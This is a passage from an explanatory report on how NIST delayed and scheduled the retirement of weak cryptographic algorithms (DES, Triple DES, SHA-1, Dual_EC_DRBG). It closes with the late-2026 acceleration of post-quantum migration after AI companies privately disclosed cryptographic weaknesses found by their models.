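This delay matters less because NIST sets many deadlines well in advance. The 2019 version already contained the schedule for retiring Triple DES, so the retirement took effect without a new edition. NIST can also act through other documents. Before it published the draft of the third revision, it had already dropped DSA from its digital signature standard and announced on its website that it would retire SHA-1. As a result, an agency has to check several documents, not just SP 800-131A, to learn an algorithm's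 current status.

Validation can also delay the replacement for a retired algorithm. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes the case of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in many products. Its developers added two quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025, but the library did not receive its validation certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later. Each vendor still has to build the validated version into its own product and test it. An agency usually can't do this itself, especially if the manufacturer has built the library into the program, because updating the separate copy on the agency's computer then has no effect.

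By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 validation records in Hurst's collection covered either of the new algorithms. An agency could therefore have a deadline to stop using an old algorithm but no approved product to replace it with.

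## How long did DES, Triple DES and SHA-1 stay in use after they were known to be weak?

US agencies kept using weak algorithms for years, sometimes decades, after the first serious warnings. NIST withdrew DES 30 years after cryptographers first objected to its short key, and about seven years after a small nonprofit built a machine that could break it in days. NIST approved Triple DES in 1999 as a stopgap meant to last about two years, but agencies could encrypt new data with it until the end of 2023. Federal agencies are due to stop using SHA-1 at the end of 2030, 25 years after researchers found a serious weakness in it.

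### DES and its 56-bit key

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, published IBM's design for DES in March 1975 and made it a federal standard in January 1977. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who tries them one by one will find the right key, on average, after trying half of them.

The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thought this number was too small as soon as he read the proposal. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls first estimating that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and his colleague Martin Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day. The government took the possibility seriously enough that a 1976 workshop, described in an NBS report, worked on designing such a machine.

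The NBS replied publicly that DES would resist any practical attack for its expected life, and said it would review the standard every five years. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the algorithm from around 2000, gives that expected life as 15 years. The critics answered that much encrypted data would stay sensitive for more than five years, and they correctly predicted that DES would be very hard to change once it was in wide use.

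Some critics also suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA) had added a secret way in when it recommended changes to the substitution tables at the heart of the algorithm. The changes actually made DES stronger against attacks that academics did not discover until much later. The main problem with DES was its key length, which everyone could see from the start, though it was unclear when computers would be cheap enough to exploit it.

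### Four reviews and no successor

The NBS and NIST did carry out the reviews. They reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993, and again in 1999 with restrictions.

At the third review, NIST asked the public whether it should reaffirm DES for another five years, withdraw it, or revise the rules for using it. According to NIST's *Proposed Reaffirmation of FIPS 46-1, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1992), reaffirmation would have kept DES as the only approved method for protecting unclassified data. Withdrawal would therefore have left agencies without an approved cipher until NIST issued another.

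In 1993, while this review was under way, Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research published a detailed design for a machine that would cost about $1 million and find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. Diffie recalls Wiener saying that a director at the company could have hidden the cost in an ordinary budget. NIST reaffirmed DES that December. In *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2*, it promised to consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998, when the algorithm would be more than twenty years old.

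NIST reasoned that the key was long enough for the expected life of the standard, and that agencies that needed more security could encrypt three times with different keys. This was a defensible argument that DES was adequate in 1993. But a new cipher takes years to choose and many more to install, so NIST also needed to ask whether DES would still be adequate by the time a replacement was ready.

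### The 1998 machine

In 1997 RSA Data Security offered a prize for breaking a message encrypted with DES. Volunteers pooled computers across the internet and won it in about five months. Winning a second prize, in early 1998, took 39 days. Diffie pointed out that such networks could win contests but were not much use to a real attacker, who needs to keep the work secret.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, removed that objection in July 1998 with a machine built from custom chips. It tried about 90 billion keys a second. The average time to find a key at that speed is

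½ × 2^56 / (9 × 10^10) ≈ (3.6 × 10^16) / (9 × 10^10) ≈ 400,000 seconds,

or about 4.6 days. The machine won its contest in only 56 hours, which was partly luck. At the 88 billion keys a second that EFF reported, 56 hours is enough to try about a quarter of the keys.

The EFF said the machine cost less than $250,000. According to Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms involved, most of this was for one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 ordinary computers, found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

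The EFF said it built the machine to rebut US officials' claim that multimillion-dollar computer networks would need months to break one DES message. It accused the government of pressing industry to use DES or something weaker so that investigators could still read people's messages. The EFF was campaigning against that policy, so its account of the government's motives needs some caution. But if the EFF was right, part of the delay in retiring DES came from officials who benefited from weak encryption and had little reason to hurry.

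### Choosing AES and withdrawing DES

NIST had begun looking for a successor to DES 18 months before the EFF's machine appeared. It announced the plan on 2 January 1997 and called for candidates on 12 September, according to NIST's overview of the project. The new cipher had to be public and support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

Cryptographers submitted 21 designs, of which 15 met the entry conditions. They spent two years attacking one another's work and comparing the designs' speed on hardware from large computers to smart cards. NIST cut the list to five in August 1999, chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in October 2000, and approved it as AES in November 2001. The process took nearly five years, so if NIST had started at its 1993 review, AES could have been ready at about the time the EFF built its machine.

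Before AES was ready, NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) restricted DES to existing systems and made Triple DES the preferred algorithm. Agencies that needed new equipment for an old DES system were to buy Triple DES products where feasible and run them in a DES-compatible mode. They could later switch to Triple DES without buying equipment again, which is a simple form of cryptographic agility.

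NIST proposed withdrawing DES altogether in July 2004 and received comments from 15 organisations and individuals. Seven supported withdrawal, and five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised questions about the transition. The other three opposed it because they and others had invested heavily in DES products. The comments and NIST's replies appear in the Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005). Commenters mentioned that banks used one of the related standards to disguise customer data and broadcasters used DES to protect television signals.

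NIST answered that the 1999 standard had already told agencies to start moving away from DES, and it withdrew DES on 19 May 2005. It kept the specifications online for private users, marked as inadequate for government information, and covered products already in use in a separate transition plan. It also told agencies to re-encrypt their old DES data with a stronger algorithm, which helps only if nobody has already copied the DES-encrypted version.

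Diffie predicted in 1998 that the huge investment in DES equipment would outweigh any proof of its weakness, because "cryptosystems have nine lives". By 2004 most of the resistance to retiring DES seems to have gone, at least among people who wrote to NIST, as only three of the 15 comments objected. By then they had also had an approved replacement for several years.

### Triple DES, the stopgap

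Triple DES applies DES three times to each block of data:

*C* = *E*(*K*₃, *D*(*K*₂, *E*(*K*₁, *P*))),

where *P* is the original block, *C* is the encrypted one, *E* and *D* are DES encryption and decryption, and the *K*s are keys. The middle step is a decryption for the sake of compatibility. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES.

Encrypting only twice with DES would add very little security. An attacker who knows one original block and its encrypted form can encrypt the original with every possible key, decrypt the encrypted form with every possible key, and look for a match between the results. That takes about 2^57 operations instead of the 2^112 needed to try every pair of 56-bit keys, although it requires a vast amount of storage. The same method reduces the security of three-key Triple DES from 168 bits to about 112, which is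 still ample against a search for the key.

NIST expected Triple DES to protect agencies until AES arrived, "probably in 2001", and then to coexist with it during a gradual transition. The 1999 standard set no end date. Around the same time, NIST's history of DES listed speed as the main short-term advantage of AES, because Triple DES seemed likely to stay secure for a long time. Agencies with working Triple DES equipment therefore had little reason to replace it.

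### Relaxing the deadline for two-key Triple DES

Some products used a version of Triple DES in which the first and third keys are the same. Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener published an attack on it in 1991. If the attacker has 2^*n* blocks of text and their encrypted forms, all made with the same keys, the strength is about 120 − *n* bits. NIST assumed that an attacker might collect 2^40 such blocks, or almost nine terabytes, and so rated the two-key version at 80 bits.

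In 2005 NIST announced that it would raise the federal minimum security strength to 112 bits by the end of 2010. It therefore proposed in a 2009 discussion paper, *The Transitioning of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes*, to disallow two-key Triple DES after 2010, both in new products and in those it had already validated. But in the same paper NIST admitted about the whole move to 112 bits, "We've learned that this is not so easily done."

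NIST later relaxed the proposal. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011) gave agencies until the end of 2015, provided they encrypted no more than 2^20 blocks, or about eight megabytes, with the same keys. At that limit, the formula gives 120 − 20 = 100 bits of strength. The extension lasted five years, but the limit made the algorithm safer in the meantime. NIST kept to the new deadline. A month before it, *SP 800-131A Transitions and Related Implementation Guidance* (Roginsky and Vassilev, 2015) still told vendors that the exception would end on time.

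### The small blocks

Three-key Triple DES had a different weakness, which longer keys could not fix. DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits, so there are only 2^64 possible encrypted blocks, and repeats appear sooner than one might expect. Among *n* blocks there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^64. The expected number of matches is therefore

*n*² / 2^65.

When Triple DES encrypts 2^32 64-bit blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, the expected number of block collisions is one half. For AES, whose blocks are 128 bits long, the expected number for the same amount of data is about 2^66 times smaller.

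A match reveals something about the text. In a common mode called CBC, the software mixes each block of text with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. If encrypted blocks *i* and *j* are identical, then

*P*ᵢ ⊕ *P*ⱼ = *C*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *C*ⱼ₋₁,

where ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit. An eavesdropper can see everything on the right-hand side. If one of the two original blocks is something predictable, such as the standard opening of a web request, the eavesdropper can work out the other, which might be part of a login token.

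NIST knew about this problem before it approved Triple DES. The AES competition, which began two years before that approval, required 128-bit blocks because of it, according to NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017). The problem became urgent in 2016, when Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent, of the French research institute Inria, demonstrated the attack, which they called Sweet32, on real internet protocols, including the one that protects web browsing. A full attack needed about 785 gigabytes of traffic, a large but possible amount for one connection.

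In July 2017 NIST announced plans to cut the amount of data that one set of Triple DES keys could encrypt from 2^32 blocks to 2^20, and urged everyone to move to AES as soon as possible. It was only then starting to draft a timetable with an end date, almost 18 years after approving Triple DES as a stopgap. Under the timetable, published in 2019, Triple DES was deprecated through 31 December 2023 and disallowed for protecting new data after that date (NIST, 2023). NIST had earlier expected to allow it until 2030, so new evidence brought the deadline forward.

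### SHA-1 and collisions

SHA-1 reduces any document to a 160-bit hash. NIST had standardised an earlier version in 1993 and replaced it with SHA-1 in 1995.

A collision is a pair of different documents with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible documents than hashes, so the security of SHA-1 depends on nobody being able to find one. By the same counting as for encrypted blocks, an attacker who hashes about 2^80 documents can expect to find two that match. Matching one particular document takes about 2^160 attempts, because the attacker can no longer use just any pair.

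In February 2005 three Chinese cryptographers, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu, announced a way to find collisions in SHA-1 with about 2^69 operations, 2,048 times fewer than its designers had intended but still too many for anyone to carry out at the time. NIST responded in March 2006 by telling agencies to stop using SHA-1 as soon as practical for signatures and other purposes that depend on collision resistance, and to use the SHA-2 family for those purposes after 2010. SHA-2 had been a federal standard since 2002.

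The 2005 attack on SHA-1 mattered most for signatures, because a signature on one document is also valid for any other with the same hash. But the attacker had to create both documents, and could not match one that somebody else had already written or recover a password from its hash. Checksums, password storage and message authentication codes therefore looked safe for longer.

In 2011 Barker and Roginsky also extended the signature deadline by three years, to the end of 2013, for SHA-1 and for signing keys with only 80 bits of strength. They gave two reasons for extending it for the keys. First, mathematicians had been slower than expected at factoring large numbers. They had only just factored a 768-bit number, after six months of computing, and the 1,024-bit numbers in common use were expected to be about a thousand times harder. Second, some widely used protocols still required 1,024-bit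 keys.

The evidence about factoring was a good reason to keep the keys longer, but it has no bearing on SHA-1. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged the attacks on SHA-1 but rated it at 80 bits for signatures "for the purpose of discussion". However, they warned agencies to avoid it for the riskiest uses, such as signing the certificates used to authenticate other people's keys.

NIST also dropped its 2009 proposal to disallow existing products that used SHA-1 for simple hashing, such as checksums, after 2010. Its 2011 rules accepted SHA-1 for all purposes other than signatures, with no end date. In 2015, Roginsky and Vassilev told vendors that products could still sign with SHA-1 inside TLS and SSH, the protocols that secure websites and remote logins.

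In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first public SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash, using about 2^63 calculations. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more flexible attack that lets the attacker choose how each of the two files begins. In December 2022, NIST announced that SHA-1 should be phased out of its remaining uses by 31 December 2030. This gave vendors eight years to submit products without it, but NIST advised them not to wait until the end because submissions tend to pile up before a deadline.

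### What the browsers did

Browser makers moved faster. Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting websites whose certificates used SHA-1. Certificate issuers agreed to stop using SHA-1 in new certificates from January 2016. Chrome began rejecting the remaining public SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017, about four weeks before researchers announced the first collision. Firefox finished phasing them out in February, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May, less than three years after Google's announcement.

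NIST was ahead of the browsers in one respect, because it barred agencies from creating SHA-1 signatures, including those on certificates, after 2013. But that rule applied only to agencies and let them keep accepting old signatures, which the browsers rejected too. A website owner who ignored the browsers' deadline would soon hear from visitors who saw a security warning.

The browser makers also had an easier job. Most browsers update themselves, and a website certificate lasts a few years at most, so nobody needs to read old ones. An agency may have to keep digitally signed records for decades, and may have equipment that nobody can update remotely. These differences justify some of the gap between 2017 and 2030, but they don't explain why NIST waited until 2022 to set a final date, when new products could have been using SHA-2 since 2002.

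### Dual_EC_DRBG and the loss of trust

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators in a standard that NIST first published in 2006. Encryption software uses such generators to create keys, so anyone who can predict their output can read the encrypted messages.

The generator relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* and takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can guess the few missing bits of the output, reconstruct *sQ*, and multiply:

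*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives them the next secret number and therefore everything the generator will produce. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is impractical, but whoever chose the points could have started with *d*. The points in NIST's standard came from the NSA.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone and could not show that anybody knew *d*. NIST's 2009 paper listed the generator as "OK" for new and existing products. In 2011, more than three years after the risk became public, Barker and Roginsky rated the generator acceptable, which they defined as safe to use with no known security risk.

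In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, apparently including this one. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from a draft of the standard. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) proposed listing it as disallowed, and the change became final that year. Retiring it was technically easy because the same standard already contained three other generators.

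NIST had to act on suspicion because anyone who knew *d* had every reason to keep quiet, so it could not wait for somebody to break Dual_EC_DRBG in public, as had happened with DES. That seems right for a component with good substitutes, where dropping a sound generator by mistake does little harm. The danger was also real. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had replaced the product's *Q*, presumably to gain the same advantage.

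The episode was especially damaging because the AES competition had earned NIST so much trust. Around 2000, NIST wrote that the competition's open process "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors". After the episode, NIST revised its procedures for developing cryptographic standards and published them in NISTIR 7977.

### Comparing the delays

In the table, an algorithm's retirement date is when NIST stopped, or plans to stop, letting agencies use it to protect new data. Its replacement is the first approved algorithm that avoided the weakness.

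| Algorithm | First public warning | Practical break | Replacement available | Retired | Years since warning | Years since break | Years since replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1975 | 1997 | 1999 (Triple DES) | 2005 | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Two-key Triple DES | 1991 | None public | 1999 (three-key version) | 2015 | 24 | – | 16 |
| Three-key Triple DES | 1997 | 2016 | 2001 (AES) | 2023 | 26 | 7 | 22 |
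| SHA-1 for most signatures | 2005 | 2017 | 2002 (SHA-2) | 2013 | 8 | Retired 4 years earlier | 11 |
| SHA-1 for other uses | 2005 | 2017 (collisions only) | 2002 (SHA-2) | 2030 (planned) | 25 | 13 | 28 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2007 | None public with NIST's own points | 2006 (three other generators) | 2015 | 8 | – | 9 |

Counting from the first warning somewhat overstates the delay. In 1975 a machine that could break DES was only an idea and would have been expensive to build, so agencies could reasonably use DES for a while. The delay after a practical break is harder to excuse, particularly for DES. Counting from that break may still understate NIST's delay, because an intelligence agency could have built Wiener's machine years before the EFF built its own.

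NIST needed a successor before it could retire an algorithm, but having one was not enough. It reaffirmed DES three times while there was no replacement. Once Triple DES was available, NIST restricted DES immediately and withdrew it within six years. But SHA-2 was ready before anyone had attacked SHA-1, and AES was ready 15 years before the Sweet32 attack on Triple DES, yet agencies kept using the older algorithms until NIST set a deadline and enforced it through its validation programme.

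NIST postponed deadlines when products and protocols were not ready. It had planned the 2010 deadlines in 2005, and by 2009 it could see that common protocols would not meet them. It handled two-key Triple DES best, pairing the extra time with a limit that reduced the risk. For SHA-1 signatures, it gave extra time and asked agencies to assess the risk themselves. But when NIST proposed in 2009 that agencies stop using an older group of random number generators after 2015, it kept to that date.

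Apart from SHA-1's remaining uses, the longest delay after a replacement was ready was for Triple DES, which NIST had meant to be temporary. If NIST had given it an end date in 1999, even one ten years away, agencies would have had to justify keeping it. NIST set an end date only in response to a published attack.

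## What happens when new evidence overtakes the retirement schedule?

New evidence overtook one of NIST's retirement schedules in December 2026. On 27 October, NIST had published its final plan for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms by 2035. US agencies then revealed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use today. Nobody has said officially which algorithms the weaknesses affect or how serious they are. On 3 December, NIST called for a fresh look at how long RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms would remain adequate, and it now plans to set earlier dates. Several companies have set their own deadlines, years ahead of NIST's.

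### Post-quantum cryptography

Before exchanging encrypted messages, two computers usually agree on a key using RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm, and most digital signatures depend on the same kinds of mathematics. A large enough quantum computer could break all of these algorithms. Nobody is known to have built one, but Vought (2026) warned federal agencies in a White House budget office memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that one might appear in the coming decade. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but use mathematical problems that cryptographers believe even a quantum computer couldn't solve. NIST issued its first three standards for them in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

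Agencies need to switch their encryption before a quantum computer can break it, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Signatures are less urgent, since nobody can use a quantum computer to forge one until such a computer exists. This probably explains why the government's deadlines for key establishment come before those for signatures.

### The deadlines before December

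A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography. In a November 2024 draft transition report, NIST proposed deprecating RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms with 112 bits of security strength after 2030, and disallowing both kinds of algorithm at every strength after 2035.

The White House then brought the dates forward for the most important systems. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026, and Vought's memo M-26-15 followed two days later. Under the memo, agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 listing where they use cryptography, and to start pilots in 2027. Priority systems must use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures in 2031. These include systems whose failure would do the most damage and those holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030. The remaining systems have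 until 2035. If an old system can't run the new algorithms, the agency must prioritize replacing it or shutting it down.

The memo gave agencies 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans consistent with NIST's transition report. But NIST published the final report five days after the deadline, so agencies had to plan from the draft. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the final version kept 2035 as the date for disallowing the old algorithms. The draft would have left P-256, a very common elliptic curve with 128 bits of strength, acceptable until the end of 2035. The final report deprecates every key size, so P-256 becomes deprecated after 2030.

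### The lattice paper and the undisclosed weaknesses

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack, found by its unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The security of both algorithms depends on how hard it is to find certain points in structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic had shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cryptographers concluded the new attack needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences today, but said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

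The lattice paper concerned the replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. Two days later, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some cryptography already in use. The government saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

On the same day, the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Its press release called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These systems already had an NSA deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so part of the urgency may have been unrelated to the discoveries. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI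 and Oracle backed a faster transition in a separate statement.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to those standards faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that NIST also plans to deprecate the old algorithms earlier. NIST has not yet announced the dates. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST named no algorithms and that its expression of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work.

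On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI came forward as two of the companies behind the disclosures. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

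### What is known to be weak

There is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. Two companies found them independently, the US government has confirmed that they affect cryptography in use, and British officials have confirmed an undisclosed discovery. But Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely.

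Cryptographers usually call an algorithm broken when somebody finds an attack that takes much less work than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out, so some breaks are much more urgent than others. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 operations. If a new attack needed only 2^110, an attacker performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about 41 million years. P-256 would fall just below the federal minimum of 112 bits, and NIST could retire it in an orderly way. If the attack needed only 2^80 operations, the same attacker would finish in two weeks, and continuing to use P-256 would be reckless.

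Most of the public speculation has been about P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, concluded from the list of algorithms the NSA wants operators to find that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. One of his reasons was that the guidance still allows a larger curve, P-384, and RSA for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so its new list might look the same even if nobody had found an attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

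The case against RSA is weaker. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance includes 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet move. The NSA probably wouldn't suggest this if it knew of a practical attack on RSA keys of that size. Prince's advice is a sensible precaution but not good evidence that RSA is broken.

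P-256 therefore seems the most likely candidate, but there is no public proof of an attack on it. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly.

### Acting on evidence the public can't check

The case for secrecy is reasonable. With an ordinary software bug, researchers can tell the manufacturer, wait a few weeks for a fix, and then publish the details. But no patch can fix a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to a different one, which normally takes years. Even naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, and those with AI models of similar ability might find the weakness quickly.

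But secrecy makes NIST's system of statuses hard to use. An agency can't weigh the risk of using a deprecated algorithm if it doesn't know which algorithm is weak or by how much. It can't tell whether to start with a website that uses P-256 or a payroll system that uses RSA. Soghoian fears that organisations will panic, rush the changes without the years of planning and testing that went into the Year 2000 upgrades, and take important systems down.

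Investors had the same difficulty. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

By contrast, outside cryptographers could examine the lattice paper and quickly established that it posed no practical threat. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic could safely publish an attack that nobody can carry out. But the group had also seen the work before publication, so outside review can start before a paper is public. The government could let a few independent cryptographers examine the secret findings and publish only an estimate of each algorithm's remaining security strength. Attackers would still learn which algorithms to study, but agencies would know which ones to replace first.

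In a related proposal, Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers, allow them to talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. That seems right because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and many cryptographers have distrusted it since Dual_EC_DRBG. Even if its warning is honest, people who can't see the evidence have to decide how much to trust the agency.

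The public may see even less of the evidence in future. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI cryptography work, and that new NSA rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause and denies that it is slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If the NSA adopted the reported rules, it would have great influence over which weaknesses NIST and the public hear about, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI oppose slowing legitimate research. They argue that cryptography earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and that American labs aren't the only ones looking for weaknesses.

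### Companies that moved before NIST

On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys held by certification authorities, which vouch for websites' identities by signing their certificates. Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate depends on one of these keys. Google also encourages website operators to stop using P-256 for their own keys, but the March deadline applies to the authorities' keys. According to Johnson's report on NIST's timetable, Google gave no reason for singling out P-256.

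The date comes nearly four years before NIST would deprecate P-256 under its final report, and nearly nine years before NIST would disallow it. Website operators have about 14 weeks to replace the certificates. With SHA-1 certificates, NIST acted first, barring agencies from creating them about three years before the main browsers stopped accepting them, and the research on the weakness was public. Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027, and will move critical systems sooner.

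| Issued | Source | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Presidential memorandum | Complete the federal migration by 2035 |
| November 2024 | NIST's draft report | Deprecate 112-bit RSA and elliptic curves after 2030; disallow all strengths after 2035 |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14412 and M-26-15 | Priority systems: key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures in 2031; other systems by 2035 |
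| October 2026 | NIST's final report | Deprecate all strengths after 2030; disallow them after 2035 |
| 2 December 2026 | NSA | Speed up the migration of national security systems immediately |
| 3 December 2026 | NIST | Earlier deprecation dates planned, but not yet announced |
| Early December 2026 | Google | Chrome rejects certification authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027 |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 |

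It makes sense for companies that know about a weakness to protect their own systems quickly, but Google's decision also affects many other people. A federal agency with a public website must meet Chrome's deadline or alarm its visitors, even though NIST still approves P-256. NIST normally publishes its reasons and invites comments before retiring an algorithm. Google doesn't have to do either, and a small certification authority or website operator has little chance to object.

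NIST could regain some control by publishing a provisional date for retiring P-256. It could disallow the curve for new certificates and still permit legacy use for old signatures. If NIST knows that P-256 is sound, it should say so just as promptly, because Chrome's deadline has already given people a reason to doubt the curve.

### Cryptographic agility

Organisations can respond to surprises more quickly if they have cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm in a working system without rebuilding the system. Vought's memo requires priority systems to have it and describes several ways to achieve it. Engineers can put the choice of algorithm in a settings file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. They can also use a library that accepts new algorithms as add-ons, and make sure the equipment that stores the keys can handle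 more than one type. The organisation also needs an up-to-date list of where it uses each algorithm, so that it can find the ones it has to replace.

Two computers can also negotiate by listing the algorithms they each support and choosing one they share. This lets new machines talk to old ones during a transition. It also allows downgrade attacks, in which somebody interferes with the negotiation so that both sides choose a weak algorithm. Administrators therefore need to be able to turn old algorithms off completely, as the memo recommends.

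Another precaution is a hybrid, which uses an old algorithm and a new one together. In a hybrid web connection, the browser sends the information needed for both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange. The server answers both, and each side calculates two shared secrets and mixes them into one key:

session key = *F*(elliptic-curve secret, ML-KEM secret),

where *F* is a function designed so that knowing one secret doesn't help an attacker work out the key. If the undisclosed weakness turns out to break the elliptic curve, ML-KEM still protects the traffic. If somebody turns the lattice attack into a practical one, the elliptic curve still protects it against ordinary computers. This makes hybrids especially attractive while both kinds of algorithm are under suspicion, and Ivezic reports that NIST's final roadmap confirmed a way to validate them for federal use. Vought regards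 them as a stopgap, since running two algorithms takes more resources and is harder to get right.

Agility has limits because some equipment can't change its encryption during its working life, and Hurst points out that military and intelligence systems may stay in use for decades. Federal agencies may also have to wait for a validated product before they can switch. Switching algorithms doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

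### Why NIST standardises several algorithms

An organisation can switch techniques only if it has an alternative. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told CyberScoop that newly discovered flaws had eliminated at least one algorithm in every round of evaluation so far. NIST supports several algorithms so that one discovery is less likely to defeat all of them.

The best-known candidate to be broken was SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys that was popular partly because its keys were small. It used relationships between elliptic curves, an idea cryptographers had studied since 2011. In early July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its evaluation. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997 and didn't need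 a quantum computer.

That version of SIKE was meant to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. It had seemed secure for years, then failed suddenly, so a schedule that gradually raised the minimum security strength would have given no warning. The damage was small because NIST was still evaluating SIKE and no agency had to use it. If NIST had made SIKE its only standard for post-quantum key establishment, agencies would have needed to replace it immediately and would have had no approved alternative.

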